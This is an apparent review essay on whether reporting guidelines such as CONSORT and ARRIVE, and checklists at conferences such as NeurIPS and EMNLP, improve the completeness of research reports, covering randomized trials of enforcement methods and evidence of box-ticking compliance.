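Evidence on other guidelines is much thinner. *Relation of completeness of reporting of health research to journals' endorsement* (Stevens, Shamseer and colleagues, 2014) identified 101 guidelines for health research besides CONSORT, but found studies that could be used to relate reporting to journal endorsement for only nine, and usable data for seven.

Almost none of the differences between endorsing and non-endorsing journals on individual checklist items were significant. This is weak evidence that endorsement failed, because the comparisons were small, with a median of 85 papers. If those papers were split evenly, even a difference of 70% versus 50% would not have been significant at the 1% level that Stevens and colleagues used. They concluded that the evidence was insufficient either way.

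PRISMA was a partial exception. Systematic reviews in endorsing journals had significantly higher total scores, but scores within the same journals did not change significantly after endorsement. Across all guidelines, these before-and-after comparisons were even smaller, with a median of 20 papers.

Systematic reviews had room to improve before PRISMA. According to *Epidemiology and Reporting Characteristics of Systematic Reviews of Biomedical Research*, 66% of reviews in a pre-PRISMA sample stated which years their search covered, and 69% assessed the quality or risk of bias of the included studies. Only 23% formally checked for publication bias, the tendency of studies with disappointing results to go unpublished. This check takes more work than writing down the search years, and it may show that the review's main result is unreliable.

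Guidelines have also multiplied faster than anyone has tested them. By 2017, PRISMA alone had seven published extensions for particular kinds of review and eight more in development (Page and Moher, 2017, *Evaluations of the uptake and impact of the Preferred Reporting Items*).

### Would reporting have improved anyway?

A hypothetical example shows how much a background trend can distort these estimates. Journal A endorses CONSORT in 2002, and Journal B never does. An auditor records the share of trials in each journal that adequately describe allocation concealment.

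| | 2000 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Journal A (endorses in 2002) | 30% | 50% |
| Journal B (never endorses) | 20% | 35% |

Comparing Journal A with its own past gives a risk ratio of 50/30, or 1.67. But Journal B gained 15 percentage points without endorsing anything. If Journal A would also have gained 15 points without endorsement, it would have reached 45%, so endorsement added only 5 points and the true risk ratio is 50/45, or 1.11.

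A longer study inflates the before-and-after ratio more. If the trend of 3 points a year continues and endorsement still adds 5 points, Journal A reaches 65% in 2010. The ratio is then 2.17, although the effect of endorsement is the same as it was in 2005.

Comparing the two journals in 2005 also misleads. The ratio is 50/35, or 1.43, but Journal A was already 10 points ahead before its endorsement. Subtracting Journal B's gain from Journal A's solves both problems if the journals would otherwise have improved at the same rate. Turner and colleagues found some data that allowed this comparison, but too little to pool. Only four of the 53 publications in their review reported adjusting for other possible explanations.

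An early study by Moher and colleagues compared three journals that adopted CONSORT between 1994 and 1998, *BMJ*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, with *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which did not. Turner and colleagues report that the share of trials with unclear allocation concealment fell from 61% to 39% in the adopting journals. It also fell in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, so at least part of the improvement needs another explanation.

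Journal endorsement cannot explain the rise in the stroke trials' scores. The average score rose from 4.9 out of 10 in 1997–2000 to 6.8 in 2010–2016, while the share of trials in endorsing journals fell from 73% to 51%, a fall that Wilson and colleagues attribute to the growth of open-access journals. They estimate that trials in endorsing journals scored about 1.4 points higher, after adjustment for year, the journal's citation rate, trial size and several other factors. The 22-percentage-point fall in endorsement should therefore have lowered the average score by about 0.3 points. It rose by 1.9, so something else must have added about 2.2.

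CONSORT may still account for part of Journal B's improvement. Authors who learn the checklist from one journal can use it when they write for another, and a revised guideline can influence people who never read a journal's instructions. If so, subtracting Journal B's improvement would remove some of the guideline's real effect. Other rules contributed too. Two of the ten items in the stroke score concern trial registration and access to the protocol, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors pressed for compulsory registration during the same period.

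The adjusted gap of 1.4 points between endorsing and non-endorsing journals is the better evidence for endorsement. The gap was 1.9 points before adjustment, so measured differences between the trials and journals explained about a quarter of it. Unmeasured differences, such as how closely editors read manuscripts, might explain more. Endorsement probably helps a little, but these designs cannot show how much, and the risk ratios from the Cochrane review are too unreliable to use as estimates of what a journal would gain by endorsing CONSORT.

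Turner and colleagues think their review underestimates the guideline's effect, partly because some authors use CONSORT without a journal asking them to and others ignore it when a journal does. That is a fair point about the effect of using the checklist, but better journals may still have been more likely to endorse it. Three members of the team had led CONSORT's development, as they disclose in a shorter version of the review, *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*.

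### What endorsement amounted to

In most of these journals, endorsement meant a sentence in the instructions to authors. Turner and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of 165 journals mentioned CONSORT, in varying language. *Family medicine journals' endorsement of reporting guidelines and clinical trial registration* examined 43 journals, six of which required authors to adhere to CONSORT. Journals seldom mentioned reporting guidelines in their instructions to reviewers either. Stevens and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which 19 of 116 journals did, and none of those explained how to use them.

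Such weak endorsement makes the evidence harder to interpret. A real requirement might have improved reporting even where endorsement did not. And when trials in endorsing journals reported allocation concealment twice as often, existing differences between the journals are a more likely explanation than a sentence few authors may have read.

Endorsement can also produce superficial compliance. *Reporting preclinical anesthesia study (REPEAT)* compared papers on animal and laboratory studies in four anaesthesia journals. Authors reported using a guideline in 59% of papers in the two journals that endorsed reporting guidelines, against 0.8% in the other two. Most reporting items did not differ significantly between the two groups. Papers in the endorsing journals more often gave the total number of animals, but less often explained how researchers had randomly assigned them to groups. Only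 41 papers came from the endorsing journals, so the study could have missed modest improvements, but it found little sign that authors followed the guidelines they named.

Dozens of medical journals now require a completed CONSORT checklist, according to *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually*, which examines whether those checklists match the published papers. Researchers have also begun to use randomized trials to test ways of enforcing guidelines, so that trends over time and differences in journal quality don't bias the results.

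### Complete reports of badly run trials

Even a large improvement in reporting would not show that researchers were running better trials. In 1994, Doug Altman, a statistician who helped lead CONSORT's development, published a paper called "The scandal of poor medical research". He told a conference in 2015 that his only regret about the paper was having written "poor" instead of "bad", according to *Tolerating bad health research* (Pirosca, Shiely and colleagues, 2022).

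Risk-of-bias assessments can separate inadequate methods from inadequate reporting. Assessors rate a trial as "high risk" when its methods were inadequate and as "unclear" when the paper doesn't give enough information to judge. *Do acupuncture trials have lower risk of bias* compiled such ratings for 4,715 acupuncture trials. On allocation concealment, 20% were at high risk and 63% were unclear, which leaves about 17% at low risk. The share at high risk did not change significantly over five decades in any domain examined.

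Evidence from other fields is mixed. *The risk of bias in randomized controlled trials in otorhinolaryngology*, which covers 402 ear, nose and throat trials published between 1950 and 2012, is subtitled "hardly any improvement since 1950". *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials*, which covers 1966 to 2018, describes a positive trend but also an urgent need for improvement.

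Complete reporting still helps, because readers can only allow for a flaw they know about. Someone combining 100 acupuncture trials like those above would have 17 to rely on, 20 to discount and 63 to guess about. If the unclear trials divided in the same proportions as the rest, excluding them would lose 29 sound trials, and including them would add 34 with inadequate concealment. An accurate sentence about envelopes in each paper would settle most of these cases.

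The same sentences would make the field look worse, because 34 trials would move from "unclear" to "high risk" without any change in how researchers had run them. The share of trials at high risk could therefore stay flat or even rise while conduct improved, if researchers also became more open about their methods. The share at low risk can also rise without better conduct, just because reports of sound trials have started to describe their methods.

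## Randomized trials of ways to enforce reporting checklists

Several research teams have tested ways of enforcing reporting guidelines by randomly choosing which manuscripts or authors get a checklist, a reminder or an expert's comments. In most of these trials, assessors who didn't know which group each paper came from counted how many guideline items it reported adequately.

### Guidance for authors

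Guidance can make a large difference under ideal conditions. Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial*, gave 41 master's and doctoral students four hours to write the methods section of a trial report, each from the protocol of a different real trial. The section had six parts, such as randomization and blinding. For three parts chosen at random, a program called COBWEB displayed the CONSORT item, a list of details to include and an example of good reporting above the text box. For the other three, students saw only the box.

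Two assessors, who did not know which parts students had written with help, looked for details that the researchers had chosen from each protocol in advance. On a scale from 0 to 10, students averaged 7.1 with help and 5.0 without, a difference of 2.1 (95% CI 1.5 to 2.7). Their descriptions of the trial's design improved most, from 2.7 without help to 8.1 with it. Their descriptions of blinding and outcomes did not clearly improve, although students already scored above 6 on both without help.

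Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring was closely related to the tool, since the program listed the kinds of detail that assessors would look for. The students also had supervisors in the room and no stake in the trials they were describing. A student could get full marks for pointing out that a protocol lacked a detail, whereas researchers who did so when writing up their own trial would be admitting a gap in their work.

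In real submissions, the benefit was much smaller. In *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016) worked with 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a completed checklist. Editors asked authors revising a manuscript to register on a website, which randomly assigned them one of two tools. WebCONSORT produced a checklist tailored to the type of trial, and authors were supposed to report every item on it and send the completed form to the editor. The control tool only helped them draw a diagram of how participants moved through the trial.

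Ten reviewers with statistical expertise worked in pairs to score 197 revised manuscripts, without knowing which group each manuscript was in. They scored items that experts considered important and poorly reported. Authors with the checklist reported 51% of these items and the other authors reported 47%, a difference of 4 percentage points (95% CI −2 to 10).

The researchers randomized 324 manuscripts but excluded 127, mostly because they were not reports of randomized trials, although the journals had been asked to send only those. They also had to abandon a plan to record how many authors submitted the checklist, and some authors may have barely looked at it.

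Hopewell and colleagues had more precision than they had anticipated, although they write that the exclusions left them with less. Scores varied only about half as much between manuscripts as they had assumed, so their margin of error was 6 points either way instead of the 9 or so that their assumptions implied. Their interval rules out the 15-point improvement that they designed the trial to detect, but a gain of 5 points remains quite possible.

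The effect may have been small because authors received the checklist after they had already written the paper. A pilot study by the UK EQUATOR Centre, which promotes reporting guidelines, fits this explanation. The study compared 20 manuscripts before and after their authors filled in a checklist during submission to a journal. Only five authors added information to their methods sections, and their papers went from reporting 63% of items to 74%. The average gain across all 20 manuscripts was about 3 percentage points.

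The centre then tried to reach authors earlier. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, randomized 130 lead authors in the early stages of writing up a health study. Half received a Word template containing the items of the relevant guideline, with links to explanations and examples. The others received a document recommending the right guideline. To attract participants to the trial, called GRReaT, the researchers offered everyone a free expert check of the finished manuscript.

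Two members of the team scored the title, methods and results sections without knowing which authors had the template. Authors with the template fully reported 57% of items and the others 50%, a difference of 6.9 points (95% CI −4.6 to 18.4). Only 41 authors sent in a manuscript, and the researchers could use 37. With that many, the difference would have to be at least about 16 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 7-point difference as reliably would take about 200 manuscripts.

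In GRReaT, ten of the 18 authors in the template group reported using the recommended guideline, compared with eight of the 19 in the control group. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether templates work for authors who use them, but it suggests that many authors won't use them.

### A compulsory checklist that nobody checked

A journal can go further and make a checklist a condition of peer review. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 1,689 manuscripts at *PLOS ONE*, a large open-access journal, using the ARRIVE guideline for research on animals. In the intervention group, the journal told authors it would not send their paper for review until they completed a checklist giving the page where the manuscript covered each item. Papers whose authors ignored two requests went to review anyway,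 but only 31 of the 332 accepted papers in this group lacked a checklist. Nobody at the journal compared the checklists with the manuscripts.

Two trained assessors scored each of the 672 accepted papers on 38 items without knowing which group the paper was in. No paper in either group complied with the whole guideline. Since the intervention group had 332 papers, its true rate of full compliance is unlikely to be much above 1%. The median paper reported 39.5% of the applicable items in the intervention group and 36.8% in the control group. The checklist added three days to the median time that a manuscript spent in the editorial office.

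About nine in ten papers in the intervention group came with a completed checklist, but the typical paper reported fewer than half of the items. This is widespread superficial compliance, unless many authors admitted on the form that items were missing.

Only one item improved significantly, the description of how the animals were kept. The share of papers that included it rose from 52% to 74%, a difference of 22 points (95% interval about 15 to 29, calculated from the paper's counts). The item covers details such as food, temperature and lighting, which authors can easily look up and have little reason to hide.

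Hair and colleagues conclude that requiring a checklist without checking compliance has "little or no impact", though their figures fit "little" better than "no". Full compliance with 38 items was a very demanding main outcome, and the statistical correction for testing each item separately made moderate improvements hard to detect. In an exploratory analysis, the share of papers stating whether the researchers had assigned animals to groups at random rose from 29% to 42%. This information is useful to readers because random assignment guards against bias. The share reporting whether the people measuring the results knew which group each animal was in stayed at 19%.

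### Reminders and extra reviews

Peer reviewers already read the manuscript, so a journal could ask them to check it against the guideline. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, tested this in two trials. They emailed reviewers short descriptions of ten important and often poorly reported items, and asked them to check for these items and request any that were missing. One trial randomized 510 reports of randomized trials at seven journals. The other randomized 245 trial protocols at *BMJ Open*, using SPIRIT, the guideline for such protocols.

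Pairs of assessors, again unaware of which group each manuscript was in, scored the published versions. The 243 published trial reports covered 69.3% of the ten items when reviewers had received the reminder and 66.6% when they had not, a difference of 2.7 points (95% CI −2.6 to 8.0). The 178 published protocols covered 46.1% and 45.6%, a difference of 0.5 points (95% CI −5.2 to 6.3). Even at the upper ends of these intervals, a reminder would add less than one item out of ten.

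These are strong null results, but they don't show where the process failed. The reminder came in a separate email, which reviewers may have missed or ignored. Other reviewers may have asked for the missing items, but authors didn't supply them. Speich and colleagues collected some of the reviewers' comments to investigate this in another study.

*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports an earlier trial of two interventions. One was to suggest that clinical reviewers use a guideline such as CONSORT, and the other, more expensive, was to add a statistical reviewer. Each manuscript received one, both or neither. The suggestion raised manuscript quality by 0.9 points on the trial's scale (interval −0.3 to 2.1), and adding a statistician raised it by 5.5 points (4.3 to 6.7).

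The same team then tested a review based on the guidelines themselves. In *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review on quality*, Cobo, Cortés and colleagues (2011) randomized research manuscripts submitted to the medical journal *Medicina Clínica* to receive either conventional peer review alone or conventional review plus an additional one. According to *Better Reporting of Scientific Studies*, an article in *PLOS Medicine*, the additional review looked for items that the guidelines called for and the manuscripts lacked. The trial's title describes it as masked, which normally means that the people rating the manuscripts did not know which had received the extra review.

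The size of the extra review's benefit is less clear than later citations suggest. Speich and colleagues cite this trial as one of two showing a "strong improvement" in completeness. A summary from EASE, *Effect of using report guidelines during peer review on final manuscript quality* (2011), calls the improvement moderate. The trial measured manuscript quality, which is broader than completeness. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled the team's two trials of guideline checklists at *Medicina Clínica* (152 manuscripts) and estimated an effect on quality of 0.19 standard deviations (95% CI −0.22 to 0.61). That average may understate the effect of an extra review, because one trial tested only a suggestion that reviewers use a checklist.

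EASE also notes that authors had difficulty meeting high methodological standards at this stage, when it is too late to buy thicker envelopes.

### An expert who asks for what is missing

The closest check came from Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*. They randomized 24 reports of randomized trials that *BMJ Open* had sent for peer review. Half had the usual review. For the other half, David Blanco, a PhD student who had worked on reporting guidelines for two years, also compared each manuscript with eight core CONSORT items and wrote specific requests, which the editor sent to the authors with the peer reviews. One request was to specify who was blinded instead of just calling the trial double-blind.

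All 24 manuscripts already had a completed CONSORT checklist, because *BMJ Open* requires one, but before review they adequately reported only about 4.6 of the eight items on average. As with the animal studies at *PLOS ONE*, a completed checklist did not ensure adequate reporting.

Two senior researchers, who did not know which group each manuscript was in, scored the manuscripts before review and after the first revision. The final scores averaged 7.01 out of 8 with the expert check and 5.68 without it. After adjustment for the starting scores, the difference was 1.43 items (95% CI 0.31 to 2.58). Authors revised nine manuscripts in each group. Six of the nine that received the expert check reached the maximum score, compared with one in the control group, which already had the maximum score before review.

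Editors rejected the other three manuscripts in each group, so these had no revised version to score. The researchers gave each a final score of 8 minus its starting score, because they reasoned that rejecting a badly reported trial can be an editorial success. A rejected manuscript that started with two items therefore counted as a six. This rule is odd, but the result doesn't depend on it, since leaving out the rejected manuscripts gives a larger difference of 1.75 items (0.80 to 2.75).

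The difference disappears (0.03, interval −1.45 to 1.63) only in the worst case, where every rejected control manuscript would have reached full marks and no rejected manuscript in the expert group would have improved. This is very unlikely, since none of the revised control manuscripts reached full marks.

A more serious weakness is that the trial tested one checker at one journal. Blanco had expertise in CONSORT, led the study and asked for the same eight items that the assessors would score. Other checkers might do worse, and authors might neglect items that nobody asked about.

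### Do specific requests work better?

The table orders the trials roughly by how closely anyone checked the manuscript against a guideline. "Points" are percentage points of completeness, with the COBWEB and *BMJ Open* scores converted to percentages of the maximum.

| Trial | What the researchers randomized | Intervention | Difference from control (95% interval) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
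| Barnes and colleagues, COBWEB | Parts of 41 methods sections by students | Prompts during writing | 21 points (15 to 27) | Supervised exercise, scored on what the prompts covered |
| Hopewell and colleagues, WebCONSORT | 324 manuscripts, 197 analysed | Tailored checklist at revision | 4 points (−2 to 10) | Many exclusions, use of checklist unknown |
| Struthers and colleagues, GRReaT | 130 authors, 37 manuscripts analysed | Template for early drafts | 6.9 points (−4.6 to 18.4) | 72% dropout |
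| Hair and colleagues, IICARus | 1,689 manuscripts, 672 analysed | Compulsory checklist, unchecked | No full compliance in either group; medians 39.5% and 36.8% | Main outcome too strict to show partial gains |
| Speich and colleagues, trial reports | 510 manuscripts, 243 analysed | Email reminder to reviewers | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) | Reviewers may have missed the email |
| Speich and colleagues, protocols | 245 manuscripts, 178 analysed | Email reminder to reviewers | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) | Reviewers may have missed the email |
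| Cobo and colleagues (2007), checklist | Manuscripts | Suggestion that reviewers use a guideline | 0.9 on a quality scale (−0.3 to 2.1) | Measured overall quality |
| Cobo and colleagues (2007), statistician | Manuscripts | Added statistical reviewer | 5.5 on the same scale (4.3 to 6.7) | Measured overall quality |
| Cobo and colleagues (2011) | Manuscripts at *Medicina Clínica* | Extra review based on guidelines | Moderate improvement in quality | One journal, measured overall quality |
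| Blanco and colleagues | 24 manuscripts | Expert check and specific requests | 18 points (4 to 32) | Small, with one checker |

General instructions had small or undetectable effects in every trial except COBWEB. Low power explains this for GRReaT but not for the others. WebCONSORT, GRReaT and the two trials of reminders all measured completeness as a percentage, and in all four it was slightly higher with the intervention. Averaging the four results, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a gain of about 3 percentage points, with an interval from roughly 0 to 6. This estimate is crude because the trials tested different instructions and guidelines, but it suggests that telling people to use a checklist improves completeness by at most about half an item in ten.

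The expert check at *BMJ Open* probably did much better. But its interval of 4 to 32 points slightly overlaps that range, so the true advantage could be small. Its assessors also scored the first revision, whereas Speich and colleagues scored published papers, and later rounds of review might have helped the control manuscripts catch up.

The 2007 trial gives more direct evidence because it tested a suggestion and the addition of a statistician together, on the same scale. The intervals for the two effects are far apart. However, a statistician may improve a paper in ways unrelated to a reporting guideline, such as by correcting an analysis. The 2011 trial better isolates the guideline's effect, which Blanco and colleagues describe as positive but smaller than the trial's researchers had hypothesized.

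COBWEB is the main exception to the pattern, since its gain was large even though nobody read the students' drafts before scoring them. But its prompts were specific about what to write and appeared just above the box that the student was filling in. GRReaT's templates were meant to give working authors similar guidance. Its interval reaches 18 points and overlaps with COBWEB's, so templates could still help authors a lot if they used them.

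Blanco's requests were specific, but they also came in the editor's decision letter, so authors who wanted to publish had a strong reason to comply. WebCONSORT's checklist also came through the editor, but authors could submit a revision without addressing it. A trial could separate the effects of specificity and editorial pressure by giving some authors specific comments from someone with no say over publication.

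GRReaT came close, by accident, to testing whether specific comments can work without an editor's authority. After scoring the manuscripts, its researchers sent every author a report on missing items, although they had no influence over any journal. Nineteen authors answered a later survey, and all 18 who had received the report before submitting said they had changed their manuscript. People who answer such surveys are probably more conscientious than most, and the researchers didn't check the changes, so this is only weak evidence that such comments work.

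None of this shows that the added sentences are true. Blanco's requests included model answers from the CONSORT guidance, and an author who had forgotten how a colleague prepared the envelopes could copy the example's wording. The assessors could not have detected this, because they judged only whether the manuscript contained an adequate description. COBWEB's assessors looked for facts taken from the protocols, but the students had no motive to misreport them.

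Speich and colleagues cite one trial that did compare papers with an outside record. Jones and colleagues gave peer reviewers the main outcome that researchers had entered in a trial register, so they could check whether the manuscript had changed it. Agreement between the register and the published paper did not increase. Reviewers could again choose whether to act on the information, and nobody was responsible for making authors explain a mismatch.

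### What expert checking costs

Blanco spent an average of 87 minutes on each manuscript. The gain was 1.43 items, so each additional adequately reported item took about an hour of expert time. Well-reported manuscripts took him about as long as poorly reported ones, so a journal could not save much time by sending him only the better ones.

Journals could check randomized trials with little extra staff time. Speich and colleagues found 510 eligible trial reports in two years at seven journals. At Blanco's pace of 87 minutes per paper, checking them all would take about 370 hours a year, or less than a quarter of one full-time job across all seven journals. Larger fields would need more staff. At the time of the ARRIVE trial, *PLOS ONE* published about 5,000 papers a year with experiments on live animals, and checking those at the same pace would take more than 7,000 hours, or about four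 full-time jobs. These estimates assume that a checker covers only a few core items.

Less experienced staff would be cheaper but might make inconsistent requests. In GRReaT, two reporting specialists often disagreed about whether a passage satisfied the guideline, and they needed at least an hour per manuscript on average to settle their differences. Hair and colleagues also found limited agreement between assessors on some items and recommend shorter guidelines that leave less room for interpretation.

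Peer reviewers could check reporting for free, but many editors oppose this. In a survey that Blanco and colleagues cite, editors generally said checking went beyond the reviewers' role and might make their reviews worse. Some feared reviewers would have less to say about a study's importance and novelty. The journal *Trials* already uses specialist reviewers to check reporting, and Speich and colleagues urge other journals to do the same.

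Struthers and colleagues doubt that journals will generally pay for expert checks and suggest that funders, regulators and universities take on more of the responsibility. Universities could check manuscripts before submission, when authors have more time to find missing details. Software such as the language-model assistant that Goldberg and colleagues tested at NeurIPS in 2024 might also reduce the cost.

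## How authors answer checklists at machine-learning conferences

Most randomized trials of checklists took place at biomedical journals. Conferences in machine learning and computational linguistics have usually given their checklists to every author at once, so researchers have no control group. They do have thousands of completed forms that show how authors treat a compulsory checklist.

### Code and error bars in 2019

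NeurIPS tried out a reproducibility checklist on the final versions of its 2018 papers, then made it compulsory for every submission in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the checklist as one part of a wider program. The conference also expected, but did not require, accepted papers with new algorithms to come with code, and it invited outside researchers, many of them students on university courses, to try to reproduce accepted papers.

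Fewer than half of the conference's papers came with code in 2018. In 2019, 40% of submissions included code, and 74.4% of accepted papers did in their final version. The checklist probably contributed little to this increase. The code policy addressed sharing more directly and set the final version as the deadline, and authors, particularly those from companies, tended to wait until then to share their code. Code sharing was also becoming common elsewhere. The International Conference on Machine Learning reached 67% in the same year by encouraging authors to share code and promising to consider it in its decisions.

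Authors answered each checklist question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and could add a comment. Most (89%) said they had described how they ran their experiments, but 36% said that error bars, which show how much a result varies, did not apply to their paper. These groups must overlap, so for at least a quarter of all submissions, authors reported describing experiments but said error bars did not apply. Some may have had good reasons, but "not applicable" is also the most comfortable answer for anyone who left error bars out, because answering "no" means admitting an omission.

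The program included a rough check on one answer. When authors said they had provided code with their submission, at least one reviewer confirmed it in 71.5% of cases. The unconfirmed answers may still have been true, since a reviewer can easily miss a link or a file. Reviewers reported 5,298 times that a submission came with code, but only 2,255 times that they had looked at it.

### The broader impact statements of 2020

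The following year, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its ethical aspects and possible consequences for society, both positive and negative. The statement did not count toward the page limit, and the conference promised not to reject a paper solely because of it. Authors whose work was very theoretical could write that the request did not apply to them.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Half had 138 words or fewer. The longest, at 4,337 words, was for the paper on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Researchers effectively opted out of writing a statement for about 10% of papers. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for application papers. In a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference, the vast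 majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

Ashurst and colleagues also found that the average statement had 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". They call these counts a crude proxy, since an author can describe a benefit or a harm without using any of these words.

For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a random sample of 300 broader impact statements. Some mentioned only benefits, and others covered only technical contributions. Efficiency, which authors would probably have advertised anyway, was the most common theme the researchers counted, appearing in 30% of statements. Bias or fairness came up in 24%, privacy in 19% and effects on employment in 6%.

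Some statements were boilerplate. One team ended its statement by warning that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities". That warning would fit every paper on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes. Other teams used a sentence that the conference had offered for theoretical work: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence."

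Other authors gave answers specific to their own work. In a paper on predicting disease risk from genes, the authors explained that most of the underlying studies had recruited people of European ancestry. The predictions were therefore more accurate for those people and could widen existing gaps in health, which a hospital could take into account when using them.

Even if many of the statements were poor, the requirement did make authors discuss a subject they had mostly ignored. Nanayakkara and colleagues contrast the statements with an earlier study of influential machine-learning papers, which found that authors hardly ever discussed benefits or harms to society. In 2020, 90% of papers included at least an attempt at a statement, as did 75% of theory papers, whose authors were explicitly allowed to skip it.

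In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a question on its new checklist: "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" The program chairs said authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. An advantage of the question was that authors could not satisfy it by listing benefits, as they could with the statement. However, any discussion of harms now counted toward the page limit. The conference allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements, but authors could fill it with results. Ashurst and colleagues point out that the change made disclosure harder to study, because authors could discuss harms anywhere in the paper. By 2024 the question covered positive as well as negative impacts.

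### "Yes" answers and acceptance

For many questions on the 2019 NeurIPS checklist, submissions whose authors answered "yes" had a higher acceptance rate. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed 10,405 anonymous responses to a checklist that natural language processing (NLP) conferences introduced in 2020. They similarly found that the more items authors answered with "yes", the more likely their paper was to be accepted.

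These comparisons are between authors who gave different answers to the same checklist, so they don't show that the checklist improved papers or that reviewers noticed an improvement. The same pattern could arise even if the checklist had no effect. For example, experienced research groups might usually report error bars and also write better papers for other reasons.

| | Submissions | Answer "yes" on error bars | Accepted |
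|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced groups | 400 | 80% | 35% |
| Other groups | 600 | 40% | 15% |

If a paper's answer doesn't affect its chance of acceptance, either among experienced groups or among the others, the conference accepts 112 of the 320 "yes" papers from experienced groups and 36 of the 240 from the others, or 26% overall. It accepts 82 of the remaining 440 papers, or 19%. The "yes" papers do better by nearly 8 percentage points only because a larger share of them come from experienced groups.

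Pineau and colleagues warn that they could not rule out explanations of this kind, such as a paper's topic, and their own data support the warning. For some questions about figures and tables, papers marked "not applicable" also had a higher acceptance rate. Ticking that box adds nothing to a paper, so the papers must have differed in some other way. The pattern disappeared among papers whose reviewers had found the checklist useful, and the researchers could not explain why.

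Acceptance is also a poor measure of whether a paper improved. Pineau and colleagues describe an experiment at the 2014 conference in which two groups of reviewers judged the same tenth of the submissions. The groups disagreed about 57% of the accepted papers. Also, if reviewers prefer a form full of "yes" answers, a false "yes" would help an author as much as a true one.

Some authors may have reasoned this way. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) reports that Magnusson and colleagues found some authors had given the same answer to every item, such as all "yes" or all "no". Few authors could truthfully give either set of answers. Answering "yes" to every item also puts a paper at the top of the scale that Magnusson and colleagues compared with acceptance, whatever the paper contains.

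Magnusson and colleagues also found evidence that authors reported more about efficiency, summary statistics and model settings after the checklist was introduced. This is more direct evidence on whether the checklist changed papers, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison. The field may already have been moving toward fuller reporting, as medicine was when journals endorsed CONSORT.

### 73,922 answers at EMNLP 2025

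In 2025, EMNLP published the completed checklists of its accepted papers, along with the authors' justifications. Jinnath and Zhao collected them for 1,809 papers in the main conference and 1,405 in Findings, a companion track for papers with a narrower contribution or less exhaustive tests. The Responsible NLP Research checklist has 23 questions, so the collection contains 73,922 answers. Software that included a language model extracted the answers from the published files. When the researchers checked 71 checklists by hand, they found three errors in 2,911 items.

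Most groups of questions on the form begin with a general one, such as whether the researchers used human annotators (people who label data). Authors who answer "yes" go on to more detailed questions. For each of these, they must give a section reference if they answer "yes" and an explanation if they answer "no", but they don't have to add anything if they answer "not applicable".

In the main-conference papers, 2,074 "no" answers needed a justification. Jinnath and Zhao classed 44.9% of the justifications as failures because 721 had ten words or fewer and 213 were empty. They describe these as poor or bad-faith answers.

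A word count cannot show whether an explanation is adequate. In an appendix, Jinnath and Zhao give an example of a proper explanation, from authors who had not discussed licences: "The artifacts are used with their original license." At eight words, it would fail under their rule. Many questions need only a short answer, and an evasive sentence of 11 words would pass. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge the problem and recommend that people read the justifications in future work.

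Authors left about one in ten required justifications blank, which is more solid evidence. Their papers still appeared, despite the threat of desk rejection for systematic omissions.

Every author has to answer the question "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% did not discuss any, which they treat as surface compliance and a breach of professional ethics. However, they count only 223 "no" justifications, about 12% of the papers. The other 41% or so presumably answered "not applicable".

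Authors who answer "no" admit that they left something out, while those who choose "not applicable" claim that there was nothing to discuss. That may be true of a study of verb endings in a dead language, but it is hard to believe of two in five papers at a conference where large language models are a main subject. Still, nobody has read these papers to see how many had risks worth discussing, so the 53% is not a rate of negligence.

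At NeurIPS in 2020, only about 10% of papers opted out of the impact statement. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because they come from different fields and an author could fill an impact statement with benefits alone. Still, the difference is what one would expect if a question is easier to avoid when authors only have to tick a box than when they have to write a paragraph. NeurIPS now requires a justification even for "not applicable", which makes checklist questions somewhat harder to avoid.

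Authors who answered "no" to the question on risks left the explanation empty in 17.1% of cases, or about 38 papers. Those who answered "no" to the question on whether they had reported their use of AI assistants did so in 3.1% of cases. It is harder to explain why a paper ignores its risks than to say that a program only corrected the grammar, which takes a few words and causes no embarrassment.

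A "yes" on a checklist is useful only if the section it cites answers the question. Jinnath and Zhao found that some authors who said they had discussed risks cited a limitations section that covered only technical weaknesses. This is clear surface compliance, but Jinnath and Zhao give it as an example and do not say how often it occurred. They linked most of the section references to the text of those sections, so someone could now count such cases.

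Jinnath and Zhao calculated a "concentration score" for each checklist, which is the number of references to sections divided by the number of different sections referenced. A checklist with 12 references to four different sections scores 3. The average was 2.42. They called 132 checklists problematic because they scored above 4, and the worst had more than 40 references to fewer than five sections.

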